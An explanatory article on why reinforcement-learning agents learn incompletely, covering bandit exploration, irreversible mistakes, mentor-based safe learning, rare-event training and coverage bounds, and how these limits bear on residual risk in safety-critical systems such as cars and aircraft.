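# Incomplete learning in reinforcement-learning agents and its risk in safety-critical systems

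## Reinforcement learning, safety-critical systems and residual risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. The best-known success of reinforcement learning is AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, but engineers also use the method to control robots and other autonomous machines. Some of those machines are safety-critical systems, meaning that their failure can cause death, serious injury or other severe harm. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, gives aeroplanes, cars and nuclear reactors as the typical examples.

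A program that learns from experience learns only from the situations it happens to encounter, so it can perform very well on an ordinary day and still have no sound response to something that happens once in a million trips. In the strict sense, incomplete learning means that a learner settles on a way of behaving before it has found out which way is best. People also use the term loosely for any lasting gap in what a program has learned. Such a gap might make a program lose an occasional board game, but in an aircraft or a car it may account for much of the danger that remains once the ordinary problems are solved.

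### Training a policy

The agent is the program that acts, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each moment the environment is in some state. For a self-driving car, the state includes the car's position and speed, the shape of the road, and the movements of everyone nearby. The agent observes as much of the state as its sensors pick up and takes an action, such as braking. The environment then passes into a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number for how well things are going. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, writes the policy as π(u | x), the probability of taking action u in state x.

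An episode is one complete run, from a starting state to an ending such as arrival or a crash. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards. Distant rewards usually count for less, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route is slightly better. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over everything that might happen when the agent follows that policy.

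Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error, so engineers usually let them practise in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes two typical set-ups from the AI company DeepMind. In one, an agent drove a car in a racing simulator and earned reward for moving forward without crashing. In the other, an agent controlled a simulated human body with 21 degrees of freedom and earned reward for staying on its feet. Each driving episode began with a randomly generated track. The policy, a neural network, took in an observation and put out an action, and the simulator calculated the result and the reward. From time to time, the learning algorithm changed the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make actions that had led to high returns more likely. The humanoid agent trained for 300,000 episodes.

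A reinforcement-learning agent has to work out which actions were right from rewards that may arrive long afterwards. Its actions also affect which states it encounters next, and therefore what it can learn from. A driving agent that learns early to keep to the middle of the lane will gather very little experience of recovering from the verge.

If there are only a few states, an agent can fill in a table with an entry for each one. If the rules of the environment are also known, *policy iteration*, which alternates between scoring a policy and improving it, is certain to reach the best policy given enough rounds, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains. Real problems have far too many states for this. If ten quantities describe a car's situation and each can take a hundred values, there are 10²⁰ states, and a simulator that visited a billion of them every second would need more than three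 thousand years to visit each one once.

A neural network gets round the problem by generalising. It uses the same weights for all states rather than a separate entry for each, so every training example also alters its output for states the agent has never visited. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, says that this lets the network assign an unseen state to "some (hopefully appropriate) value or class". The network produces an action even in an unvisited state, but that action is in effect a guess, extrapolated from states that resemble the new one in whatever respects the weights capture. The guarantees that hold for tables do not carry over to neural networks, and Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists the belief that they do among the practical pitfalls of the field.

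### Familiar, rare and unseen situations

The training distribution is the set of situations an agent meets in training and how often it meets each one. The operational distribution is the equivalent for the deployed system. Coverage is how well the training distribution represents the situations a policy will meet in use. Three things that might happen to a car trained in a simulator of city streets illustrate these terms.

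A driving agent may have encountered slowing traffic on a dry afternoon many thousands of times in training. If its policy handled this situation badly, it would have received low returns long ago. The agent can still make errors in familiar situations, but training tends to reduce them.

The simulator can generate a scene in which a child runs out from behind a parked van at dusk in the rain, but perhaps did so only twice in hundreds of thousands of training episodes. Two examples have little influence on the weights. Because the scene belongs to the training distribution, a longer run would eventually supply more examples.

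If a driving policy was trained in a simulator with no standing water, a road flooded by a burst water main lies outside its training distribution. Training ten times as long in the same simulator would still include no floods, so the policy's response depends entirely on how the network happens to extrapolate.

In practice, it is hard to distinguish a rare situation from an unseen one. The National Academies point out that camera images contain so many pixels that every input is quite far from every other, so it is unclear what it would mean for the training data to cover a new one. They add that existing methods have difficulty telling whether a given input is well covered, so the flooded car may get no warning that its training did not prepare it for the situation. The frequency of a situation can also differ between training and deployment. Heavy snow may occur in one simulator episode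 in ten thousand but every second day in the city where the car is used.

### Residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, give it a simple mathematical form. Let x be a scenario, meaning a whole sequence of events, and let P(x) be the probability of that scenario in operation. Let f(x) be 1 if the outcome is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Then

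Residual risk = E[f(x)] = Σ P(x) f(x),

where E stands for the expected value and the sum runs over all scenarios. Since f is only ever 0 or 1, this is just the probability that a scenario drawn from the operational distribution ends badly. P depends on the surroundings (roads, weather, other people) and also on the system itself, because a car that brakes late gets into different scenarios from one that brakes early. Changing the policy therefore changes both which scenarios are unsafe and which ones occur.

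A hypothetical example shows where the risk tends to be concentrated. Suppose nearly all the scenarios a driving policy meets are familiar, and it fails in one in ten million of those. One scenario in a thousand is rare, and the policy fails in one in a thousand of those. One in a million is unlike anything in training, and the policy fails in half of those. The three groups contribute about 1 × 10⁻⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the total failure probability per scenario. Familiar scenarios make up nearly all driving but only about 6% of the risk, so eliminating every failure in them would barely reduce the total.

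The 0-or-1 version treats a broken wrist and a plane crash alike. He and colleagues allow f to be a more general measure of harm, and the number of deaths would be one natural choice.

### What average return hides

Reinforcement learning improves average return, and researchers usually report average return, but a policy with a high average can still be unsafe. Suppose a safe episode earns 100 and a crash earns 0. A policy that never crashes averages 100, while one that crashes once in 100,000 episodes averages 99.999, a difference too small to notice.

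A heavier penalty for crashing lowers the second policy's true average, but a test of 10,000 episodes would usually not show the drop. With a penalty of a million points, the true average falls to about 90, which is easy to tell from 100. However, the chance that the policy never crashes in such a test is (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. In that case, the penalty never enters the data and the measured average is still 100.

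If the same policy is used in a fleet of vehicles that together run a million episodes a day, the expected number of failures is 1,000,000 × 0.00001, or ten a day. This is more than in the test only because the policy runs more times.

The example is close to a real case. After 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues studied fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. In about 91% of 10,000-episode tests, it would not have fallen at all.

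### Severity, irreversibility and identical copies

A fall in that simulator means one failed episode. The same gap in a robot that lifts hospital patients could kill someone, although the network and its failure rate might be identical. Safety engineers therefore don't judge failures by frequency alone. The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is.

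A reinforcement-learning agent can learn from crashes in a simulator because the simulator resets, the algorithm adjusts the weights, and the next attempt goes slightly better. Crashes on a real road are irreversible, so a policy that needs a few hundred examples of an accident to learn to avoid it can't be allowed to collect them there.

Copying a trained network also copies the gaps in its skill. Human drivers have gaps too, but these differ from person to person. If a new style of road sign exposes a gap in a network that runs a thousand cars, every car that meets the sign is liable to make the same mistake, although one good fix also reaches the whole fleet. Copying also undermines redundancy, the traditional defence of safety engineering. If two separate systems each fail once in 100,000 uses, independently, and an accident requires both to fail, the chance of an accident is one in ten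 billion. If the second system is a copy of the first and receives the same inputs, both fail together and the chance is still one in 100,000. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator on certifying large aircraft, recommends a special analysis to confirm that failures assumed to be independent really are, including a check for shared design errors.

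### Reference failure rates

How small is small enough depends on the field, and two figures serve as common points of reference.

For civil aircraft the figure is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion. FAA guidance ties the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. A "major" failure may have a probability of around 10⁻⁵ per flight hour and a "hazardous" one 10⁻⁷. A "catastrophic" failure, which means multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, must be at 10⁻⁹ or below, and no single failure may be enough to cause it. The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided by a hundred,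 so 10⁻⁹ applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. It is a design benchmark, and the FAA states that it is neither an accident-rate goal nor sufficient evidence of safety alone.

*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, puts US traffic deaths at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025 and 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026, down from 1.38 in 2021. These rates count actual deaths from crashes of all causes, so they aren't directly comparable with the aviation limit. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, assumed only to give a sense of scale, the 2025 rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving.

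### Reducing the risk and showing that it is low

Anyone who wants to use a learned policy in a safety-critical system has to make the residual risk small and show that it is small before people's lives depend on it. Doing one does not accomplish the other. For example, a policy that fails once in 100 million episodes is a thousand times safer than one that fails once in 100,000, but passing a 10,000-episode test without a failure would barely help a regulator tell them apart. The safer policy has a 99.99% chance of passing, and the other has a chance of about 90%. More varied training, or a separate guard that blocks dangerous actions, can reduce the risk itself, while road tests and simulations of rare events mostly provide evidence about it. A mathematical proof of safety, where one is possible, would show that the policy is safe under the conditions the proof assumes.

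## Why an agent stops exploring before it has learned everything

When a reinforcement-learning agent tries an action it is unsure about, it passes up one that it already knows works. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. They usually study it in a simple setting called the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several options ("arms") and receives a random reward each time. Its choices don't affect the rewards available later, and it learns only about the option it chose.

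Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) applied the bandit model to a seller who does not know how customers will respond to different prices. Even a seller who plans perfectly may never discover the best price. An unlucky run of early customers can make further trials of that price look too expensive, and the seller then rationally settles on a worse one for good. This is incomplete learning in the strict sense, which *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) defines as a positive probability that the learner chooses the best option only finitely often, even if it runs forever.

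### Giving up on the better option

Suppose option A succeeds half the time and the learner knows this. Option B succeeds 80% of the time, but the learner starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures with B, B's expected success rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is at least 1/2 exactly when s ≥ f. A greedy learner always picks the option with the higher expected success rate. If it favours B at ties, it stays with B until failures first outnumber successes, and then switches to A. Results from A carry no information about B, so B's expected success rate stays below 1/2 and the learner never returns to it.

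Let q be the probability that this ever happens. The first try fails with probability 0.2, and the learner gives up at once. If the first try succeeds, B is one success ahead, so the learner gives up only if B first loses that lead and then falls one behind. Each of those two drops has probability q. Therefore

q = 0.2 + 0.8q².

The solutions are 1 and 0.25. The smaller one applies because B succeeds more often than it fails, so q = 0.2/0.8 = 25%. One learner in four stays with A permanently and loses an average of 0.3 successes per round. Most of these learners give up on B after failing on the first try, which accounts for 20 of the 25 percentage points.

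The greedy learner does not account for how a try now might improve its later choices. A more patient learner would keep trying despite some bad luck. If it stopped only when failures outnumbered successes by two, the probability of giving up would fall to 0.25², or about 6%, and with a margin of three it would be 1.6%. The best stopping rule is more complicated because it also depends on the number of tries so far, but one can calculate a limit to the patience of any learner that discounts future rewards.

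If the discount factor is 0.99 and B fails four times in a row, B's expected success rate falls to 1/6, so another try gives up an expected 1/2 − 1/6, or a third of a success. Even if one more try would reveal B's true rate, the learner would gain only if that rate was above 1/2, and the expected gain is (1/2)⁶/6, or about 0.0026 successes per round. Over all later rounds, with discounting, this is worth 99 × 0.0026, or about 0.26 successes, which is less than the third given up. The learner therefore stops trying B after four straight failures at the latest. If B's true success rate is 0.8, its first four tries all fail in 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of runs, so the probability of incomplete learning is at least 0.16%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner stops after two straight failures at the latest, and the probability is at least 4%. Raising the discount factor toward 1 can make the probability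 as small as one likes, but it stays above zero for every discount factor below 1.

A seller who can set any price, not just one of two, can still stop learning too early, even though it can run small experiments that lose little revenue. Suppose there are two possible demand curves and they cross at some price. Sales at that price are the same on either curve, so the seller can't use them to tell which curve is the true one. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2012) shows how a learner can gradually get stuck at such a point. As its estimate approaches the value where the uninformative action looks best, its actions become less informative, so each result changes the estimate less. The paper proves that this can happen even if the learner values experimentation, but the proof covers only learners that discount the future heavily.

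### Greedy learners in general

For decades researchers believed that greedy learners fail in most bandit problems, but they had proved it only for special cases. Banihashem and colleagues gave a general proof. They showed that a greedy learner's expected regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option, grows in proportion to time. Under the best algorithms, regret grows only with the logarithm of time. Moderately optimistic learners, which rate each option somewhat above its average reward so far, can fail in the same way, but the probability of failure falls exponentially as optimism increases. Pessimistic learners, which rate uncertain options below their averages, do no better than greedy ones.

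A group can give up on the better option even when each member has some reason to explore. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) proves this for a sequence of users who share their results and make several choices each, so that a user has some reason to experiment early in order to choose better later. The paper also proves that this failure is typical for any fixed number of choices per user.

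Greedy learners can still do well when circumstances vary a great deal and rewards depend on them in a simple, linear way, because different circumstances make different options look best and the learner ends up trying them all. Ordinary traffic may vary enough for a driving agent to learn routine driving this way. The agent is much less likely to learn how to handle burst tyres and flooded underpasses, because a single car may never meet them.

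The usual remedy is to make the learner strongly optimistic about options it has neglected. The algorithm UCB1 adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's average. This margin grows while the option goes unused, so the algorithm eventually returns to every option. In the example above, going back to B loses at most one success.

### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo

A car that experiments with steering into oncoming traffic may be wrecked and unable to try anything else. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning excludes such cases by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without this assumption.

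The theorem concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal. Let V*(h) be the highest expected discounted reward that any policy could obtain after a history h, and let V^π(h) be the expected discounted reward that the agent's own policy π obtains. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the gap V*(h) − V^π(h) shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the history grows. This standard is lenient because it compares the agent only with what is possible from its current position, so a car at the bottom of a cliff counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there.

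The theorem is that for such an agent every event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible. The proof begins by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose, for example, that it accelerates for five seconds on a wet bend a hundred times and then never does so again. There is a conceivable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 101st attempt. This environment is implausible, but a computer could simulate it, and an agent that must become optimal in all such environments has to test for it. The same argument applies after the 101st attempt and every later one, so the agent repeats the manoeuvre infinitely often as long as wet bends keep occurring.

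If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, it survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero. If ε is one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 0.005%. The agent escapes this only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that it never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring destruction about. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. An example is a car locked permanently in a garage, which can neither crash nor drive anywhere.

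The theorem assumes that the agent runs once, without resets, and cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. An event counts as accessible only if the opportunity for it recurs for ever in recognisable circumstances, with some fixed minimum chance of success within a fixed number of steps. The theorem's "No Heaven" assumption excludes true environments where the agent can come to earn near-maximal reward for ever, because the agent could safely stop exploring once it was earning that reward.

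No real car satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions. It runs for a limited time, and its engineers would rule out an environment in which the 101st skid leads to an enormous reward. The theorem also gives no timescale, so it does not imply that any particular machine will wreck itself. But it is a good reason for designers not to aim for an agent that is certain to become optimal in every possible environment.

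An agent can protect itself by declining some experiments, but its learning may then stay incomplete. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always pays 1/2. A second pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to its never paying. At the start, a single trial of the second action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103, and a further trial is worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action. The agent is right to stop trying, even though the second action might start paying at step 101.

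*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the dilemma to the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If it can learn only by acting, it can do no better than guess. Complete learning therefore requires dangerous trials, and an agent that refuses them will have gaps in what it knows. Engineers can let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator, have a separate guard veto some of its trials, or let it ask someone who already knows.

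### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They proved that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. They also tested it on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed over control on about 7% of steps. The proof does not guarantee safety, because Mentee can still generalise badly and make a disastrous mistake while in control.

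In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent whose objective is to maximize its chance of getting through T steps without catastrophe. At each step, the agent faces a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through all T steps. Regret here is the mentor's chance minus the agent's.

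Results in this field often refer to *sublinear* quantities, which grow more slowly than the number of steps T, so their average per step approaches zero. For example, an agent that asks √T questions asks 100 in 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 in a million (0.1%). Sublinear growth is a sensible goal for questions but a poor one for fatal accidents, because a fleet that killed √T people in T trips would meet it while killing 1,000 people in a million trips. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows, which they call *subconstant* regret.

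In the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs for long enough and the number of questions it asks its mentor grows more slowly than its running time. This holds even when the mentor is certain to avoid a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and makes the right action in each section independent of the others, so an answer in one section is useless in the rest.

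Suppose an agent takes a million steps across 10,000 equally common sections and asks 1,000 questions. In at least 9,000 sections it gets no answer and has to guess. If it guesses wrong about half the time, it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. If each wrong action has, on average, a one-in-40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

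An agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns of behaviour a family can produce. They also assume that the situations are not too concentrated on a few special cases, though they can drop this condition if they use a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension. Their algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, asks the mentor occasional questions at random, and lowers the weight of candidates that disagree with the answers. Before acting, it also checks whether the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks if not. The weighting limits the number of wrong actions, and the check limits how dangerous each one can be. Regret and the rate of questions both approach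 zero.

In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of situations whatever the agent does. In the later paper by Plaut and colleagues, the agent's actions affect which states come next, it cannot return from some states, and it has to earn reward as well as survive. Regret and the number of questions the agent asks both grow sublinearly.

### Is there a competent mentor?

These guarantees are relative to the mentor, so if the mentor is bound to have an accident eventually, an agent can match that record without being safe. Plaut and colleagues accept this limitation. They think high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists, it may be better to drop the application.

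A mentor, such as a surgeon, only needs to reliably do something sensible, not recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out some complicated, disastrous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, even if they could not identify it as disastrous. Even this weaker requirement can be hard to meet in rare situations, because the mentor may have little experience of them either, just as few drivers have ever handled a burst tyre at speed.

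A real mentor may also answer too late. In the models, the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A surgical robot can often wait, but a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 31 metres every second. Keeping a qualified person on call for every machine in a large fleet would also be expensive.

### Does knowledge carry over between similar states?

Both papers by Plaut and colleagues need an assumption they call *local generalisation*. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′, they assume

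|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

for some constant L. In other words, using the mentor's answer from a nearby state can add only a little danger. Without some such assumption the agent could not afford any mistakes at all, and they show that this is too much to ask even when the mentor's policy is learnable.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how one measures distance. Two camera images of a junction may differ only in the few pixels that show whether the traffic light is red or green, yet the right actions are opposite. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good encoding would place such images far apart, and that the agent does not need the encoding, only a reliable measure of how far the current state is from those it has asked about. But such a measure would be a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they acknowledge nobody has built.

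The number of questions is another obstacle. If n numbers describe a state, the later paper's bound on the number of questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the guaranteed rate of questions falls to 1% after 10⁸ steps when n = 1, but only after 10⁴⁴ steps when n = 10. The algorithm might do much better than this worst-case bound, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from existing data would help considerably, but they say it is not ready for practical use.

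Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) do not make the similarity assumption in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent considers every environment that a computer could simulate. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent allows for the possibility of a large loss, −L. Once it expects high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take control at random to explore, with a probability that falls to 1% by the millionth step. The agent matches or outperforms its best mentor on all but a sublinear number of steps. If L is large enough, it also never triggers a given kind of event before a mentor has.

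This protection works best for events that are simple to describe, because the required L doubles with each extra bit of description. A catastrophe that depends on an intricate combination of weather, road layout and traffic could need a very large L, and a larger L makes the agent more cautious about everything. The agent also avoids harmless new events along with dangerous ones, so it may never achieve things that its mentors could not. No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested an approximation.

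An agent with no mentor can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero reward and gives the agent no new information. The paper assumes that the policy works well in familiar situations and that its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. Under these assumptions, an agent that keeps its experiments close to what it knows achieves sublinear regret if situations come from a fixed distribution. If every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, and the agent's only safe choice is to abstain every time. The approach also depends on abstaining being harmless, which is usually true for a warehouse robot that stops but not for a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

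## Why trained policies fail in rare and unseen situations

Engineers can avoid most of the dangers of exploration by training an agent in a simulator and fixing its weights before deployment. The policy then stops experimenting, but it also stops learning, so any gaps left by training remain. Dangerous events may have been too rare in training to have much effect on the weights. The policy may encounter situations that its training data barely covered. Training may not have determined which of several behaviours is right, or the policy may have learned to pursue the wrong goal. One accident can have several of these causes, but each needs a different remedy.

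### Rarity

A learning algorithm usually changes the weights in small steps. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the objective on each sample in a training batch, then averages the results. This average estimates the gradient, the direction in which the weights should move. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) examines how reliable this estimate is when almost none of the samples are relevant to safety.

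Take a single weight. Let X be one sample's contribution to the gradient, and let μ be the average of X over the whole training distribution, which is the true gradient. Liu and Feng divide the samples into critical ones, which make up a fraction ρ of the total, and normal ones, whose contributions cancel out on average. One way to estimate μ is to average X over all n samples in the batch. Another is to set X to zero for every normal sample before averaging. Both estimates are correct on average, but they differ in variance, which measures how much an estimate jumps about from one batch to the next:

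Variance using all samples = (E[X²] − μ²)/n

Variance with normal samples set to zero = (E[C X²] − μ²)/n

Here C is 1 for a critical sample and 0 for a normal one.

Liu and Feng then assume that X² is on average as large for normal samples as for critical ones. Critical samples therefore supply a fraction ρ of E[X²], and the second variance becomes (ρE[X²] − μ²)/n. This is at most ρ(E[X²] − μ²)/n, or ρ times the first variance, so ordinary training has at least 1/ρ times the variance of training that ignores normal samples. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. In their example ρ is 10⁻⁶, so ordinary training has at least a million times the variance and would need at least a million times as many samples to get an equally steady estimate.

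With the same ρ, the chance that a batch of 10,000 samples contains no critical sample is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. In those batches, the weights change only in response to ordinary driving. About one batch in a hundred contains a critical sample and, if all critical samples contribute equally, pushes the weight about a hundred times harder than the true gradient would. The policy therefore learns about emergencies from occasional large updates, with about a hundred unrelated updates between them.

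The factor of 1/ρ depends on the assumption that normal samples are as noisy as critical ones. Liu and Feng justify it by noting that a network starts with random weights, so its gradients are about equally erratic everywhere early in training. The assumption becomes less plausible later, because a policy that handles routine driving well often gets small gradients from it, while a crash still produces a large one. If X² is on average r times as large for critical samples as for normal ones, the factor falls to about 1 + 1/(ρr). With r = 1,000, it is about a thousand instead of a million, and if normal samples contribute nothing, it is 1.

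Rarity still makes the gradient estimate noisy in that last case, because ignoring normal samples does not produce more critical ones. If every critical sample contributes the same amount and normal samples contribute nothing, the typical error of a 10,000-sample estimate is still ten times the size of the gradient. Reducing the error to the size of the gradient takes about a million samples per batch. The 1/ρ factor may therefore overstate the noise late in training, but informative events are still scarce.

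Liu and Feng stress that the critical samples must include near misses as well as crashes, because the algorithm has to compare what led to a crash with what avoided one. Parts of a crash recording may also be uneventful and useless for training, so someone has to decide which moments matter before training can concentrate on them. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists too little exposure to dangerous scenes as a main obstacle to safe driving policies.

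People learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of practice and very few emergencies. Liu and Feng take this as a sign that a better learner might work out how to handle rare events from its knowledge of normal ones. If so, the curse applies only to methods that need examples of each kind of emergency.

When a policy fails because a situation is rare, the training logs will contain that situation, but only a few times. Policies trained from different random starting weights will probably respond to it differently, since much depends on when the few examples appeared during training. Adding more examples should also reduce the failure rate. If the policy still fails after thousands of them, rarity is probably not the cause.

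### Poor coverage

A policy's actions help determine which situations it encounters, so a situation can be rare in the training data but common in use. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives a bound on the error this can cause in agents that plan. Such an agent uses a learned model of its environment to predict the results of different actions, then picks the actions with the best predicted return.

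Suppose the return from an episode always lies between 0 and 1. Let V be the expected return that a policy would really obtain, and let V̂ be the expected return that the learned model predicts for it. Let η be the model's average prediction error per training episode, measured in bits. Now choose a number c of at least 1, and call a situation poorly covered if the policy reaches it more than c times as often as the training data did. Let δ(c) be the probability that the policy enters at least one poorly covered situation during an episode. Then

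|V − V̂| ≤ δ(c) + √(0.35 c η),

where 0.35 is a rounded value of (ln 2)/2. Strictly, V is the value under an ideal predictor that averages over every environment the agent might be in. If there is only one possible environment, V is the true value.

To prove the bound, Suwandi follows each episode until the policy first enters a poorly covered situation. Up to that point, the policy has visited every situation at most c times as often as the training data did, so the model's total error is at most cη. Pinsker's inequality converts this into the square-root term. After that point, the model could be completely wrong, and the predicted and real returns could differ by as much as 1. The policy enters a poorly covered situation with probability δ(c), which gives the other term.

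For example, if η is a millionth of a bit, c is 100 and δ(100) is 0.1%, the bound is about 0.007. The same bound applies to the error in the predicted probability of any event, such as a crash. If the model predicts that a policy never crashes, the real probability could be as high as 0.7% per episode. Guaranteeing a crash probability below one in a million would require δ(c) below one in a million and η below about 3 × 10⁻¹² bits, even with c = 1, so the result is more useful for understanding where errors come from than for certifying a car.

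A model can predict all its training data perfectly and still be wrong about an action that the data doesn't include. If a policy takes that action with probability q, the error in the policy's predicted value can be as large as q. A planner can make this error much worse because it searches for actions with high predicted returns, so it tends to pick those whose returns the model overestimates.

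In one of Suwandi's examples, each training episode consists of 20 random choices between left and right. Every sequence earns 0.5 on average except 20 lefts in a row, which earns 0.25. The model predicts 0.75 for that sequence, but the sequence comes up only about once in a million training episodes, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the model's average error. The planner then chooses 20 lefts in every episode and earns half of what it could have earned. If the model had underrated a good sequence instead, the planner would have avoided it and never discovered the mistake, much like the greedy bandit learner that gives up on the better option.

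A rare action in a rare circumstance can be much rarer in the training data than either alone. Suppose one training episode in a thousand has black ice, and the policy that collected the data swerved hard in one episode in a thousand, whether or not there was ice. Only about one episode in a million then shows a hard swerve on ice. Adding icy episodes will show what a swerve does on ice only if the data-collecting policy sometimes swerves in them. A model can also have a low average error and still predict very badly after a rare event. If the event occurs in one training episode in 100,000, the model's error for the rest of that episode can be up to 100,000 times η.

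An engineer would need to know δ(c) to use the bound, but Suwandi does not claim that anyone can estimate it from an arbitrary finite data set. A situation missing from 10,000 recorded episodes might occur once in 20,000 episodes or never, and an engineer can't tell which from the records. The new policy's chance of reaching the situation is also unknown before deployment, and calculating it from the learned model would depend on that model exactly where it is least reliable. The proof also defines a "situation" as the entire history of the episode so far, and hardly any two drives have the same history. Grouping similar histories would make counting easier, but the proof would then not apply. The probability of reaching a situation also depends on who else is present, since an opponent looking for faults could deliberately steer the policy into unfamiliar situations.

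Many driving policies choose actions directly, without planning. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related bound on the loss of any policy that is close to optimal in the histories it met in training and arbitrary in all others. When the policy is nearly perfect in familiar histories, the bound depends mainly on the share of time the policy spends in unfamiliar ones, with later steps counting for less. The bound is loose, and with a discount factor of 0.99 it becomes uninformative once that share reaches 1%.

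Failures caused by gaps in the training data often begin before the dangerous moment. A self-driving car might make a move that was unusual in training, such as a late lane change, and several seconds later be in a situation the data didn't cover. If the agent plans ahead, its records may contain a confident and overly optimistic prediction from just before the failure. More data from the same drivers or simulator policy will do little to prevent a repeat.

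### Ambiguity about the right behaviour

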